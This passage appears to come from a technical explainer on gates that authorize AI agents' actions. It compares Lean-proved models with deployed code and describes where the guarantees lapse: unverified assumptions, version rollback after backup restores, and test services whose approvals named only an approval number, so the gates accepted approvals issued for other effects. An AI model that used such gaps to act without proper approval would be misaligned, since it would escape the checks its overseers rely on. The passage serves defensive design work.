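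An outside service could close the gap between check and action by accepting conditions with the request and testing them as it acts. Conditional web requests already do this for a resource's version. But most of the facts that a payment or an email depends on, such as a manager's approval or a team's remaining budget, are not in the recipient's system, so the recipient can't test them.

### A proved model and running code

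A proof about a gate applies to a model of the system. The guarantee holds for deployed code only if the code behaves like the model, and each theorem assumes part of that match without proving it.

The Lean proof treats a signature as a simple mark of authenticity and a commit as an indivisible step. It does not verify the cryptography, the Python services or recovery after a crash, and it does not cover policy changes while the system runs, which an operator would surely make. Its version comparison assumes that a resource never returns to an earlier version number, but restoring a backup could break that assumption. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* compared the model with 60 recorded runs, and the outcomes agreed, but these runs covered only 20 combinations of case and defense.

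The paper's prototypes for separate services do not meet every condition of the theorem. In one set of tests, the claim about the ticket specified the version that the agent had observed, but the theorem requires the version at which the owner gave approval. The two versions were the same in those tests, so this had no effect, but they could differ in a real deployment.

MasuGate's proof leaves a similar gap. It assumes that the code supplied by each service reads the right facts, names them all and updates them along with the effect. Peng and Wu tested their prototype under contention and counted violations. They found none, which is good evidence for those workloads but doesn't prove that the code meets these assumptions.

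A small mismatch between the code and the model can void the guarantee. The Lean model requires each approval to specify the whole effect it permits. In three of the study's test services, approvals contained only an approval number, and both CommitGate and the final atomic check accepted approvals issued for other effects. This did not contradict the theorem, because the code did not satisfy its definition of an approval. After a 30-line change that put the whole effect into each signed approval, the services rejected all six mismatched cases.
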